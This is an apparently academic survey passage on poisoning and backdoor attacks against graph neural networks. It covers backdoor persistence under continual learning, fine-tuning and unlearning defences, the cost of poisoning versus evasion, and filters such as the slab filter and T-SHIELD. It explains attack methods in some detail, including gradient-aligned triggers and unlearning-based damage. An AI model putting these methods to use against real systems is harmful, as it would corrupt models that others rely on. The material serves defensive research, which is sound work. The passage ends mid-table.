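Here $q_0$ is the cosine similarity between $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{cl}}$, and $q_1,\dots,q_R$ are the similarities between $g_{\text{bd}}$ and the clean gradients of $R$ random subsets of the training nodes. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences between these similarities. The loss is low when $g_{\text{bd}}$ is closer to the overall clean gradient than to the subset gradients. When $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{cl}}$ point in similar directions, a small step that trains the backdoor into the model also improves its clean predictions.

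For each poisoned node, the attacker computes how the trigger shifts the node's vector after each layer of the GNN. The propagation term $\mathcal L_{\text{prop}}$ penalises shifts in later layers that differ in direction or length from the shift in the first layer.

### The argument for persistence

Li and colleagues define the gap between the two losses as $\Phi(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\mathcal L_{\text{cl}}(\theta)$. After task $t$, the backdoor loss is therefore

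$$\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t)=\mathcal L_{\text{cl}}(\theta_t)+\Phi(\theta_t).$$

Continual learning keeps the clean loss on the first task low. If the gap also stays small, the backdoor loss stays low and the trigger keeps working. A later update $\Delta\theta$ changes the gap by about $(g_{\text{bd}}-g_{\text{cl}})^\top\Delta\theta$, so similar gradients keep it stable. The theorem turns this into a bound:

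$$\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t)\le\mathcal L_{\text{cl}}(\theta_1)+\delta+\Phi(\theta_1)+(C+2LD_t)\sum_i\|\Delta\theta_i\|+L\sum_i\|\Delta\theta_i\|^2.$$

Here $\theta_1$ denotes the parameters after the attack, and $\delta$ is the increase in clean loss that the protection allows. $C$ bounds the difference between the two gradients at the clean model from phase 1, $D_t$ is the farthest the parameters have moved from that model, and $L$ bounds how fast the gradients can change.

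The bound is only useful if the later updates are small in total, and a model that must learn 68 more classes may change a lot. Part of $C$ measures how the gradient changes when clean nodes receive the attacker's label instead of their own. This part depends only on the clean nodes and the frozen model, so the choice of trigger can't change it, although Li and colleagues argue that alignment shrinks it. The clean gradient is also close to zero once the model has fitted the first task, so its direction may mean little. The evidence that the damage persists therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

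### Results on CoraFull

Li and colleagues tested two settings. In one, the model's input includes the task each test node belongs to, so it chooses only between that task's two classes. In the other, it chooses among all the classes it has learned so far. The table shows percentages after the last task for PDGNNs, an attacked model that stores compressed summaries of old nodes and their surroundings and replays them. Clean accuracy is the average over all 35 tasks.

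| | Success, task known | Clean accuracy, task known | Success, task unknown | Clean accuracy, task unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No poisoning | – | 92.8 | – | 78.1 |
| Random subgraph (the 2020 attack) | 55.4 | 72.5 | 3.1 | 13.8 |
| GTA | 49.8 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Six other graph backdoors | 51–55 | 74–86 | 3 | 15–19 |
| LTB | 83.2 | 81.6 | 3.0 | 39.3 |
| P-Trojan | 89.4 | 85.3 | 67.9 | 58.7 |
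| BadGCL | 99.5 | 92.5 | 98.7 | 77.9 |

LTB and P-Trojan are backdoors for continual learning on other kinds of data, which Li and colleagues adapted to graphs.

BadGCL also lasted in models protected against forgetting in other ways. With the task known, it succeeded 97.9% of the time against SSRM, which penalises changes in the model's representations instead of replaying old data. It succeeded 100% of the time against TPP, which gives each task its own small set of parameters and freezes the rest. The TPP result is almost automatic, because later tasks can't overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor.

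Removing the propagation term lowered success against PDGNNs to 95.8% with the task known and 92.5% with it unknown. The alignment term matters more, because without it the backdoor faded on a large graph of products. Li and colleagues chose the alignment term's weight by comparing results after the full sequence of tasks, which a real attacker couldn't observe during the first task. The attack didn't depend on a particular order of tasks. When they shuffled the tasks of another dataset, Reddit, and poisoned whichever came first, success with the task unknown averaged 93.0%, compared with 95.5% in the original order.

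The most effective of the five existing defences tested still left the attack's success rate at 91.8% with the task known and 89.4% with it unknown, and it lowered clean accuracy by eight or nine points.

### How much the comparison proves

BadGCL's attacker has far more power than someone who only contributes data. The attacker sees the model's parameters and can change the loss function, the optimiser and the parameter updates during the first task. Such an attacker could be a dishonest employee or an outside firm that trains the first version of a model. A user who submits false nodes couldn't make the operator train in three phases. The experiments don't show how long a backdoor would last if the attacker could only add data.

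The older backdoors had probably stopped working, even though their success rate was about 50% when the task was known. Li and colleagues measure success on triggered test nodes from the first task, apparently including nodes that already belong to the target class. If the two classes are equally common, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would score 50%. Li and colleagues don't report how often the unpoisoned model assigns triggered nodes to the target class, which would show whether the backdoors still had any effect.

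The clean accuracies raise a bigger problem. The first task is one of 35, so losing it completely would lower average accuracy by at most 2.9 points. Yet with the task unknown, GTA lowers it by almost 62 points, although the other 34 tasks are clean and the victim replays old data. This is probably because the adapted attacks left the model unable to learn properly, rather than because GTA is so effective against general accuracy. If so, their 3% success rates show only that a broken model forgot the first task along with the backdoor, and are little evidence of how fast a competently planted older backdoor would fade.

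BadGCL avoids this problem, since its clean accuracy stays within a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's on CoraFull with PDGNNs. The results are therefore good evidence that a backdoor can last through 34 clean tasks. They are weaker evidence that protection against forgetting preserves the backdoor, because all four models attacked have such protection. Planting the same backdoor in an unprotected model would have tested this directly. In a related experiment, the first task reappeared as the 5th, 10th or 15th of 20 tasks, and the attack's success rose each time. This fits the explanation, provided the repeated data no longer contained the trigger.

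### Fine-tuning on clean data

Operators who suspect a backdoor often fine-tune the model on a small set of clean examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, tested this on classifiers of whole graphs, using a dataset of protein structures and the GTA backdoor. Before fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 93.9% of the time on average. The table shows its success rate afterwards for three kinds of GNN.

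| Share of clean data | Graph convolutional network | Graph attention network | GIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 84.4 | 86.0 | 42.5 |
| 10% | 79.7 | 63.3 | 35.8 |
| 20% | 63.4 | 38.9 | 22.9 |

The backdoor fades slowly, at a rate that depends on the architecture. Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose a stronger defense, GraphNAD, in which the operator fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to match the copy's intermediate layers and the relations between them. With 3% clean data, this lowered the attack's success rate to below 5%, and accuracy fell by less than five points.

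An attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (2024) plants a backdoor in a prompt, a small set of learned inputs that adapts a pre-trained GNN to a new task. Simple fine-tuning severely weakened the backdoor, so the attack trains the prompt so that the backdoor still works after small changes to the prompt's values. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning hardly changes most of a GNN's parameters. Their attacker estimates which parameters will change, alters those at random, and looks for triggers that still work. Fine-tuning then lowered the attack's success by at most 4 points, compared with up to 13 for older attacks. But the victims fine-tuned on only a few labelled nodes per class, a much milder test than 34 new tasks.

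### Early and late poison

One of the few tests of poisoning a GNN under online training comes from a study of a privacy attack. In *VertexSerum*, Ding, Duan and colleagues (2023) consider a contributor who supplies part of a graph and wants to discover private links in the rest. The contributor slightly alters the features of their own nodes so that the trained model gives similar outputs for linked nodes and different outputs for unlinked ones. The contributor then queries the model and trains a detector to recognise linked pairs from its outputs.

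For the online test, Ding and colleagues split the data into eight batches from different contributors and updated the model as each batch arrived. Poisoning an early batch revealed links better than poisoning the last one, and offline training on all the data revealed them best. The researchers suggest that early batches have a lasting effect on the model, while the last one influences only a single update.

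This differs from the result for linear classifiers with a constant learning rate, where an attacker who cares about the final model should attack late. However, the attackers' goals differ, and the online test doesn't separate the poison's effect from the detector's. In the offline experiments, the detector mattered more. On Cora, the score for telling linked from unlinked pairs within one class, where 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.854 to 0.931 when a better detector replaced an older one, and poisoning raised it only to 0.957.

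Experiments on images also suggest that early poison can do lasting harm to accuracy. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) trained models on ten classes, one after another, and poisoned one class to damage a later one. In one attack, they trained the model on handwritten 2s labeled as 9s before it learned real 9s. Such false labels lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 points, and no distance between the two classes was clearly more effective. In another attack, they kept the earlier class's label but replaced its images with images of the later class. This did the most harm, a drop of 60 points, when the poisoned class came first and the target last. Both attacks altered every example of the poisoned class. Kluss and Bunzel always used the same order of classes, so they couldn't separate the effect of timing from that of the particular digits.

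The subtler attacks, which slightly changed images of one class to lower accuracy on the next, worked poorly. For one victim, accuracy on the next class rose in five of eight cases.

Replaying old examples can either help or harm the operator. Hu and Duan found that clean examples in memory counteract a poisoned task, but *PACOL* (2023) reports that learners that replay artificial images from a generator were more vulnerable than those that limit parameter changes. False labels on 1% of the data significantly damaged the target task. A generator that learns from poisoned data may keep producing poisoned examples. An attacker could also corrupt the memory directly. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) considers an attacker who can edit the stored examples but not the model, and who flips all their labels so that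 every later update replays the flipped labels.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how long the damage from an attack on general accuracy lasts in a GNN that learns continually. The graph studies above concern backdoors or privacy, and the accuracy studies concern images.

### Removing poison after its discovery

Retraining from scratch is sure to remove the damage only if the operator finds every false item. In the film example with ten false Romance copies, deleting five and retraining raises the Action probability only from 0.40 to 0.48, and the prediction remains wrong.

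Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for node classification in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*. They swapped labels between two classes or added false edges between them, then revealed only part of the poison to the operator. They compared retraining from scratch with unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data. Four existing unlearning methods for graphs and one for other data mostly failed to restore accuracy on the two classes, even when the operator knew all the poison. One of these methods only cuts the false edges when the model makes predictions, which leaves the corrupted weights unchanged.

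The paper's own method, Cognac, alternates between two repairs. The first inverts the features of the known false nodes to find the neighbours whose predictions change most, which it treats as affected by the poison. It then moves those neighbours' vectors away from the false nodes and towards their other neighbours. The second repair raises the training loss on the known false items and lowers it on the remaining data.

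In one test on a graph of computer scientists, poisoning left accuracy on the two affected classes at 44.3%, compared with 90.1% for a model trained on fully corrected data. Cognac raised it to 79.3%, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 82.3%. On Cora, Cognac reached 75.5% on the affected classes, above the 71.1% of the model trained on corrected data, but accuracy on the other classes fell by four points. Cognac may therefore improve accuracy on the affected classes by sacrificing some on the others. It often did better than retraining without the known poisoned data, and it worked when the operator had found only 5% of the poisoned items. The method relies on neighbours usually sharing a class, and Kolipaka and colleagues tested it mainly on graphs where they do.

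*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) takes a similar approach to backdoors. Its method deletes nodes suspected of being poisoned and trains the model on the rest, while also training it not to give the deleted nodes the suspected target label. Deletion alone may not be enough because some poisoned nodes escape detection.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning itself. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an attacker who adds nodes that barely affect accuracy and later asks the operator to delete them, which privacy laws may require. The attacker designs the nodes on a surrogate model so that approximate unlearning damages predictions for everyone else. In the experiments, accuracy fell significantly. Retraining from scratch avoids this attack because the new model never sees the deleted nodes, but retraining after every deletion request could take a lot of computation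 if many people contribute to the model.

A model that has kept learning since the poisoning is harder to repair. The operator could restore a copy saved before the attack and repeat the later training, but only if the later data still exist. Many online systems discard them. Kluss and Bunzel leave unlearning in continual learners to future work, and Kolipaka and colleagues repair a model that trained once on a fixed graph.

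## Why poisoning is harder to study than evasion

Wan and colleagues measured how much evasion attacks reduce the accuracy of film classifiers. Repeating their experiment with poisoning attacks would take far more computation, and the experimenter would have to settle several questions that don't arise when the model is fixed.

### A test-time attack on film graphs

The GRABNEL attack alters one test graph at a time. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the attacker may flip up to $0.03n^2$ node pairs and may query the victim model 40 times per allowed flip, up to 20,000 queries. An average IMDB-MULTI graph has 13 nodes, each representing a person, so the attacker gets five flips and 200 queries.

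The attacker chooses queries using a surrogate model that takes little compute. This model counts how often each combination of a node's label and its neighbours' labels occurs in an altered graph, then uses Bayesian linear regression to predict the attack score and the uncertainty of that prediction. A genetic algorithm proposes new links to add or remove by taking the most harmful changes so far and moving one end of each link to another node. The attacker then queries only the proposals with the largest expected improvement under the regression. An attack on one film graph usually took less than a minute.

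The table shows accuracy on IMDB-MULTI in percent. Graph U-Net is a GNN that shrinks the graph in stages and then expands it again.

| | Graph convolutional network | GIN | Graph U-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 50.5 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Random search | 47.4 | 40.4 | 45.3 |
| Genetic algorithm alone | 47.8 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| GRABNEL | 45.2 | 38.2 | 41.3 |
| Gradient attack that knows the weights | 39.3 | 37.6 | – |

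Guessing among three film genres gives about 33% accuracy, so these classifiers had little accuracy to lose before they did no better than guessing. Evasion can push accuracy below chance, because the attacker starts from correct answers and only has to make them wrong. On a two-class protein dataset, GRABNEL lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 71.7% to 10.8%. On the film data, it made about a tenth of that network's correct answers wrong, and a fifth of GIN's. The gradient attack did twice as much harm to the convolutional network there, so GRABNEL's smaller effect doesn't show that the network is robust.

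### One query becomes one training run

The evasion attack GRABNEL tests a change by running one small graph through the network once, whereas a poisoning attacker has to train the victim network to test each change. If an experimenter sets aside 150 of the 1,500 film graphs for testing and trains for 100 passes over the other 1,350, each candidate poisoning requires processing 135,000 graphs.

A fair comparison counts GRABNEL's queries across all 150 test graphs, because GRABNEL attacks each graph separately, while a single poisoned model can be tested on all of them. At 200 queries per graph, GRABNEL needs 30,000 network runs. Trying 200 poisonings takes 27 million runs, or 900 times as many, and training also has to compute gradients. Those 200 tries would also cover a much smaller share of the possible changes, since an average test graph has 78 pairs of people to consider and the training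 collection has over 100,000.

Even choosing which graphs to poison is infeasible by exhaustive search. Dineen and colleagues attacked a toy training set of 150 graphs, and there are about $1.2\times10^{15}$ ways to pick ten graphs from a set that size. At one second per training run, trying them all would take about 37 million years.

Meta-gradients replace this search with differentiation, at a cost that Zügner and Günnemann work out for a graph with $N$ nodes, a model with $|\theta|$ weights and $T$ training steps:

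$$\text{memory}\sim N^2+T\,|\theta|,\qquad\text{time}\sim T\,N^2.$$

The first memory term covers every pair of nodes, and the second the weights at every step. Together, they limit an ordinary graphics card to roughly 20,000 nodes. The citation graph ogbn-arxiv has 169,343 nodes, so storing one number per pair would take about 115 gigabytes. *IDEA* (2023), which proposes a defence, leaves this graph out of its poisoning tests because Metattack can't handle it.

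For film graphs, the second term matters more. The matrices are tiny, but training in batches of 32 graphs for 100 passes takes about 4,300 steps. For a model with 40,000 weights, the attacker would have to store about 172 million numbers. That is feasible, but repeating the whole calculation after every flip is a greater burden.

Measuring poisoning takes more computation than measuring evasion, as *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) shows within one experiment. The benchmark alters a graph to attack one node, then tests a victim model trained on the clean graph to measure evasion. To measure poisoning, it retrains the victim on the altered graph and tests it again. With 50 target nodes per victim, the poisoning score requires 50 training runs that the evasion score does not. The benchmark used up to 453,461 training runs, and only three of the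 seven attacks and two of the victims finished on ogbn-arxiv within the 120-hour limit.

### Noise that looks like damage

A fixed model normally gives the same output for the same graph, but two training runs on the same data can produce different models. In Wan and colleagues' film experiment, the convolutional network's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over three trials.

An experimenter who searches over many poisonings can mistake this variation for success. For example, the experimenter might train one model on each of 200 poisonings that have no effect and keep the poisoning that gave the lowest accuracy. If accuracy varies normally with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the chosen poisoning will appear to lower accuracy by about 3.8 points on average, not far below the 5.3-point drop that GRABNEL really caused on the same network. To measure the chosen poisoning's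 real effect, the experimenter has to retrain on it with new random seeds and test on graphs that weren't used to choose it.

Node-classification studies already require many training runs. Zügner and Günnemann trained 50 victim models for each accuracy they report, and their attacks on Cora-ML with a 5% budget took about 2,000 training runs of the surrogate model.

### What a poisoner has to guess

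In GRABNEL, an evasion attack, the attacker can correct a wrong guess with the next query. A poisoner usually commits to the false data before the victim trains on it, without knowing the victim's architecture, learning rate or stopping rule.

Metattack's results show how much the victim's architecture alone can change an attack's effect. Zügner and Günnemann designed all their attacks using one linear surrogate model, then trained three kinds of victim on the poisoned graphs. These included column networks, which are a kind of GNN, and DeepWalk, which learns node vectors from random walks and ignores node features. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the attacker changed 10% of the edges.

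| Victim | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph convolutional network | 17.9 | 10.1 | 19.7 |
| Column network | 5.6 | 7.0 | 15.9 |
| DeepWalk with logistic regression | 16.7 | 1.2 | 55.4 |

The attack barely affected DeepWalk on Citeseer but made it perform worse than guessing on PolBlogs. An experimenter who tested only one victim model on one graph could have concluded either that the attack was ineffective or that it was highly damaging.

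Some test-time attackers can do without this knowledge. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, present TANDIS, which needs neither the victim's architecture nor the labels, nor even the task. It adds and deletes links to change a target node's surroundings as much as possible, with the change defined as

$$\delta=1-\frac{|\mathcal N\cap\mathcal N'|}{|\mathcal N\cup\mathcal N'|}.$$

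Here $\mathcal N$ and $\mathcal N'$ are the sets of nodes within $k$ links of the target before and after the attack. Almost any GNN computes the target's vector from these surroundings, so distorting them is likely to do harm. Someone poisoning a film classifier can't use this shortcut, because the test graphs are separate from the training data and stay clean.

Learning from a stream adds three variables to a poisoning study, which are the order of the data, the timing of the attack and the operator's update rule. A modest study might cover the four ways of updating a model described earlier, three learning rates, and early, middle and late attacks. With ten orders of the clean data and ten random seeds, it would need 3,600 streams for each attack method.

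The amount of computation needed to train on a stream of graphs depends heavily on the update rule. An operator who takes one gradient step per film graph processes 1,350 graphs in total, far fewer than in ordinary training. One who retrains from scratch after every ten graphs, with 100 passes each time, processes 9.2 million. A single poisoning trial therefore takes little computation under literal online learning, with one step per graph. But a result for one setting may not hold for another. For the linear classifiers that Wang and Chaudhuri studied, changing the learning rate alone changed the best time to attack.

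### Choices that can distort the result

An experimenter must decide whether the attacker can poison the validation data, and the studies of false labels and of temporal graphs differed on this. If an operator set aside every tenth film graph from a public stream for validation, some of those graphs would be false, so a clean validation set is realistic only if the operator has another source of trusted graphs.

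Tuning raises a similar problem. Ngo and colleagues choose each victim's settings on clean data and reuse them when the victim retrains on the poisoned graph, which an operator who has only poisoned data can't do. Using fixed settings instead also changes the results, and not always in the same direction. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned victims were generally more vulnerable than untuned ones, and for one poisoning attack on GIN the misclassification rate differed by 15 points on average. On PubMed, tuning made GraphSAGE, another kind of GNN, more robust.

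Studies that attack individual nodes can also pick easy targets. A common method is to choose ten nodes that the victim model classifies confidently, ten that it barely classifies correctly and 20 at random, so few of the targets have many links. In poisoning tests by Ngo and colleagues, undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. Many studies also omit a simple baseline. One such baseline, which selects nodes by their degree and features without using gradients or a surrogate model, did the most harm in 18 of 45 poisoning tests against defended models.

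Transductive tests, where the test nodes are already in the training graph, have a more basic flaw when the attack comes after training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, prove that a model can become perfectly robust in such a test by memorising the clean graph. Let $f$ be any GNN trained on the clean graph $G$. A modified model $\tilde f$ stores $G$ and uses it in place of whatever graph it receives, so for every altered graph $\tilde G$,

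$$\tilde f(\tilde G)=f(G).$$

The attacker can't change any prediction. But the model also ignores every genuine change, so it can't classify nodes that arrive later.

Gosch and colleagues came close to this result with an ordinary training method. In adversarial training, the model learns from graphs that an attacker keeps altering to fool it. Earlier studies had combined this with pseudo-labels for the test nodes, computed on the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the reported robustness came from the pseudo-labels. When they used a more flexible GNN, it memorised which features went with which pseudo-label and largely ignored the links, so its accuracy barely changed under severe attack. They recommend removing validation and test nodes from the graph during training. *EvA* (2025) repeats the warning, but reports that its own evasion attack beats older ones whether or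 not those nodes are removed.

Comparisons of evasion with poisoning can be biased because the model under evasion attack may have memorised the clean graph, while the poisoned model never saw it. Poisoning may then look more harmful relative to evasion than it would on new nodes. A poisoning study can introduce the same flaw by giving its victim model pseudo-labels from the clean graph.

### Many studies of nodes, few of whole graphs or streams

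Researchers have nonetheless studied poisoning of node classifiers extensively. Ma and colleagues focus on node classification because it is the most studied task, with or without attacks. Cora and similar graphs are small enough to train on thousands of times, and transductive learning suits poisoning attacks because the links that the model uses for prediction are already in its training data. Evasion fits this setting less well because an attacker who alters the test graph makes it differ from the graph the model trained on, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*.

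Ma and colleagues expect results on node classification to carry over to other tasks, since all GNNs combine information from neighbours. This argument is reasonable for attacks that act through a node's neighbours at prediction time, but weaker for film graphs, where poison can act only through the weights. Poisoning researchers have rarely studied whole-graph classifiers or streams, and the lack of results is not evidence of how vulnerable models in these settings are.

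### Which attack is easier to carry out

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) tests only evasion, arguing that in the most common real case the model is already trained and its operator keeps it secret. Wan and colleagues also consider it realistic that an attacker has no access to the training data, but their attacker must be able to query the victim model and see its class probabilities.

Sharma and colleagues, who designed the NICKI attack, agree that poisoning is the harder problem, because the victim retrains and the attacker must therefore solve a two-level optimisation problem. But they consider poisoning realistic in social and transaction networks, where operators retrain often as new data arrive. Both positions are sound for the systems they describe. An effective poisoning attack is harder to compute but may be easier to deliver, since a contributor to an open database needs no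 query access and doesn't have to control the input the model later classifies.

Chen and colleagues argue that current poisoning research lacks a sound definition of an unnoticeable change. A common rule limits changes to the degree distribution, but shuffling features among the nodes keeps every degree the same and can give the graph an entirely different meaning. A defender against poisoning may also have no clean data to compare with suspicious data, whereas a defender against evasion has the clean training graph. High training accuracy doesn't show that the data is clean. When Chen and colleagues gave every node in Cora a random label, a graph convolutional network still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes.

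They conclude that evasion is the better subject until someone finds a sound definition. The objection is a good reason to distrust experiments with implausible changes, such as medical papers that cite many linguistics papers. It is a less convincing reason to set poisoning aside, because a real attacker only needs to get past the checks that a particular operator performs. The memorisation argument is also weaker for the film data, because a GNN that receives only structure can't fit different labels to identical graphs. A false label on a common shape therefore affects training accuracy, although the many natural contradictions would hide the effect.

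### Which attack does more harm

Ma and colleagues call poisoning more damaging than evasion. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues supports this for undefended models, but the difference is small. When Nettack made a single change, the misclassification rate averaged across three citation graphs and four victims was 27.8% before retraining and 32.5% after.

Without defences, Nettack's misclassification rate, averaged over all budgets, was higher under poisoning (53.6%) than under evasion (49.1%). Defences reversed this order, lowering the rate to 23.6% under poisoning and 32.2% under evasion. One exception was on Squirrel, a graph whose neighbouring nodes often have different labels, where a defence called RUNG held the gradient attack FGA to 1.9% under evasion, compared with 20.5% under poisoning.

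These experiments may understate what poisoning can do, because none of the seven attacks uses meta-gradients. Like the fake-node tests of 2018, they also don't isolate the harm to the weights, because the false links stay in the graph. On ogbn-arxiv, the SGA attack caused the same average misclassification rate in a graph convolutional network before and after retraining at each of the five budgets. A few changed links among more than a million presumably had almost no effect on the weights.

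How the two attacks compare also depends on how many predictions the attacker wants to spoil. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) gives both attacks the same budget, 5% of the edges, and varies the number of test nodes. With very few test nodes, both attacks reduce a graph convolutional network's accuracy to zero. As the number grows, evasion becomes much harder, while poisoning weakens less because it also disrupts what the model learns from the labelled nodes. Poisoning's advantage is especially large on PubMed, which has the smallest share of labelled nodes.

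On film graphs, the choice of budget could decide whether evasion or poisoning looks stronger. An experiment favours evasion if it limits changes per graph, and poisoning if it fixes the total number of changes and tests on many graphs. GRABNEL is allowed to flip about five pairs in every test graph, so its budget grows with each graph it attacks, reaching some 750 flips across 150 graphs. A poisoner who makes five flips in each of 14 training graphs, about 1% of the collection, has only 70 in total, but any damage to the weights can affect every later prediction.

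## Defences and provable guarantees

The earliest defence is to screen each new item when it arrives, before the model trains on it. This can make poisoning impossible or hardly slow it down, depending on what the filter measures.

### Screening new items

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed four defences for a linear two-class model that takes one gradient step per item. The attacker knows the filter and inserts false items to bring the weights $\theta$ to a chosen target $\theta^*$. With labels $y=\pm1$ and the logistic loss, each accepted item changes the weights by

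$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,q_t\,y_t x_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. An item therefore pushes the weights in the direction $yx$, and a negative item with features $x$ pushes the same way as a positive one with features $-x$.

The simplest attack submits items whose vectors $yx$ point straight from the current weights to the target. If the filter accepts short vectors in that direction, the attacker needs a number of items proportional to $\log(\|\theta^*\|/\epsilon)$ to come within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target. Getting ten times closer then takes only a fixed number of extra items, which Wang and colleagues call rapid poisoning. Many items together push the weights in the direction of a weighted average of their vectors, so if no weighted average of acceptable vectors points towards the target, the attack fails however many false items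 are submitted.

The four defences differ in which vectors they let through:

- The norm filter rejects items whose feature vector is longer than a set limit. It accepts short vectors in every direction, so it always permits rapid poisoning.
- Under the labelling oracle, the attacker supplies only the features, and a person or program assigns the label. If the labels follow a linear rule $w$, for example, no item can push the weights away from $w$, so the attacker can't reverse the classifier.
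- The centroid filter rejects items that are too far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. It accepts an item if $|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)|\le\tau$.

The centroid and slab filters both allow rapid poisoning if their threshold is loose enough. Suppose items have one feature, and the class averages are $+2$ and $-2$. A filter that accepts items within 1 of their class average lets through positive items between 1 and 3 and negative items between −3 and −1. All of these push the weight up, so no attacker can make it negative. If the filter accepts items within 3 of their class average, an attacker can submit positive items with a value of −1 and push the weight down.

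With one feature, the centroid and slab filters are the same. With hundreds of features, clean items differ from their class average in many ways unrelated to the class, so the centroid filter needs a loose threshold to keep them. The slab filter ignores those differences.

Wang and colleagues tested the norm, centroid and slab filters on tumour measurements, the text of IMDB film reviews (not the film graphs), handwritten digits, and pictures of bags and sandals. The attacker tried to reverse the classifier by adding 80 to 200 items at the end of the stream. The norm filter was the weakest. The slab filter could block every attack while accepting 70% to 80% of the clean items.

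Both the centroid and slab filters need class averages computed from clean data that the attacker can't alter. If an operator kept updating the averages from the stream, an attacker could gradually shift both the filter and the model.

### Easy tasks recover faster

Clean data can also undo poisoning, and how fast depends on the task. Wang and colleagues prove this with two extreme cases in which the attacker adds one false item for every ten clean ones and the operator uses the norm filter.

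In the first case, the only feature equals the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Every clean item contains the whole rule, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean items. In the second, there are 10,000 features, and each clean item has a nonzero value in only one of them, so it corrects a single weight, while a false item can shift many. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can make the model misclassify at least half of the first million clean items.

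The same pattern appeared in real data when a tenth of the stream was false items. The error rate was lowest for the tumour data, which has nine features, and highest for the film reviews, where weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were false items. The best thresholds mostly accepted 70% or 90% of the clean items, and stricter ones slowed learning too much.

A film-graph classifier would be hard to defend because Action and Romance graphs overlap heavily. An operator could apply the slab filter to the vector $h_G$ that a GNN computes for each graph, but the theory assumes fixed features, and the GNN's vectors change as it trains. Screening could catch a false graph of unusual size or density. It can't catch a false Romance graph with the same shape as a genuine one, because the two are identical in structure and label.

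### Repairing the graph during training

Defences during training can still reduce the harm from poison that passes the screening. The best-known methods for node classification try to repair the graph. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2024) describes several that rely on known habits of attackers. GNN-Jaccard deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, because attackers tend to add such links. GNN-SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns, because false links tend to make the matrix more complex. Other methods learn to give suspicious links less weight.

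Robust aggregation keeps all the links but limits how much any one neighbour can affect the result. Suppose a node and its neighbours have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker adds a fake neighbour with the value 6. The mean rises from 1.0 to 2.0, while the median stays at 1.0. To move the median far, the attacker has to supply about half of the values. That is hard if the node has many neighbours, but takes only two fake neighbours if it has a single real one.

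Neither deleting links between dissimilar nodes nor taking a median over neighbours suits the film graphs. Their nodes differ only in how many links they have, and the central actor usually has far more than the others, so the filter would cut off the central actor first. A median discards the number of neighbours, which is much of the evidence a genre classifier has. Neither method protects against false genre labels.

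More generally, an attacker can plan around a known defence. For example, an attacker can evade GNN-Jaccard by adding links only between similar nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven popular defences with attacks designed for each one, and most of the defences did little or no better than an undefended network. A defence tested only against existing attacks may therefore succeed only because those attacks weren't designed to evade it.

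### T-SHIELD: filtering links in a temporal graph

T-SHIELD, which Lee and colleagues developed alongside their T-SPEAR attack, filters links in temporal graphs. It excludes links whose probability, as estimated by the model being trained, falls below a threshold. The threshold starts low and rises during training, because the model's early estimates are poor and a high threshold would then remove many real links.

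Some false links get through, so T-SHIELD also discourages sudden changes in a node's vector. It adds the following term to the loss, with a weight that the operator chooses:

$$-\sum_{(u,v,t)}\ \sum_{i\in\{u,v\}}e^{-0.01\,(t-t_i^-)}\;\mathrm{sim}\left(h_i(t),h_i(t_i^-)\right).$$

Here $t_i^-$ is the time of node $i$'s previous interaction, and sim is the cosine similarity between the node's vectors at the two times. The exponential gives a change in the vector more weight when little time has passed.

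Against the T-SPEAR attack at a perturbation rate of 0.3, the T-SHIELD defence raised TGN's score on Wikipedia from 60.0 to 76.1 (80.5 without an attack). The score rose from 48.2 to 53.9 on MOOC and from 41.6 to 45.4 on UCI. Averaged over these datasets and three perturbation rates, the relative gain was 11.2%, and filtering alone gave 11.0%. Against random false links, the gain was 5.3%.

T-SHIELD filters out improbable links, so it is unusually well suited to defending against T-SPEAR, which deliberately adds them. An attacker who knew about the filter could choose links just probable enough to pass it, but Lee and colleagues tested only T-SPEAR and random links. Even against T-SPEAR, the filter was much worse at distinguishing false links from real ones on some datasets than on others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 on Wikipedia, 0.67 on MOOC and 0.62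 on UCI.

Pal and colleagues tested T-SHIELD against LoReTTA, which deletes influential links and replaces them with false ones. The table shows TGN's score for two of LoReTTA's deletion rules.

| | Wikipedia | UCI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data, no defence | 80.5 | 44.2 |
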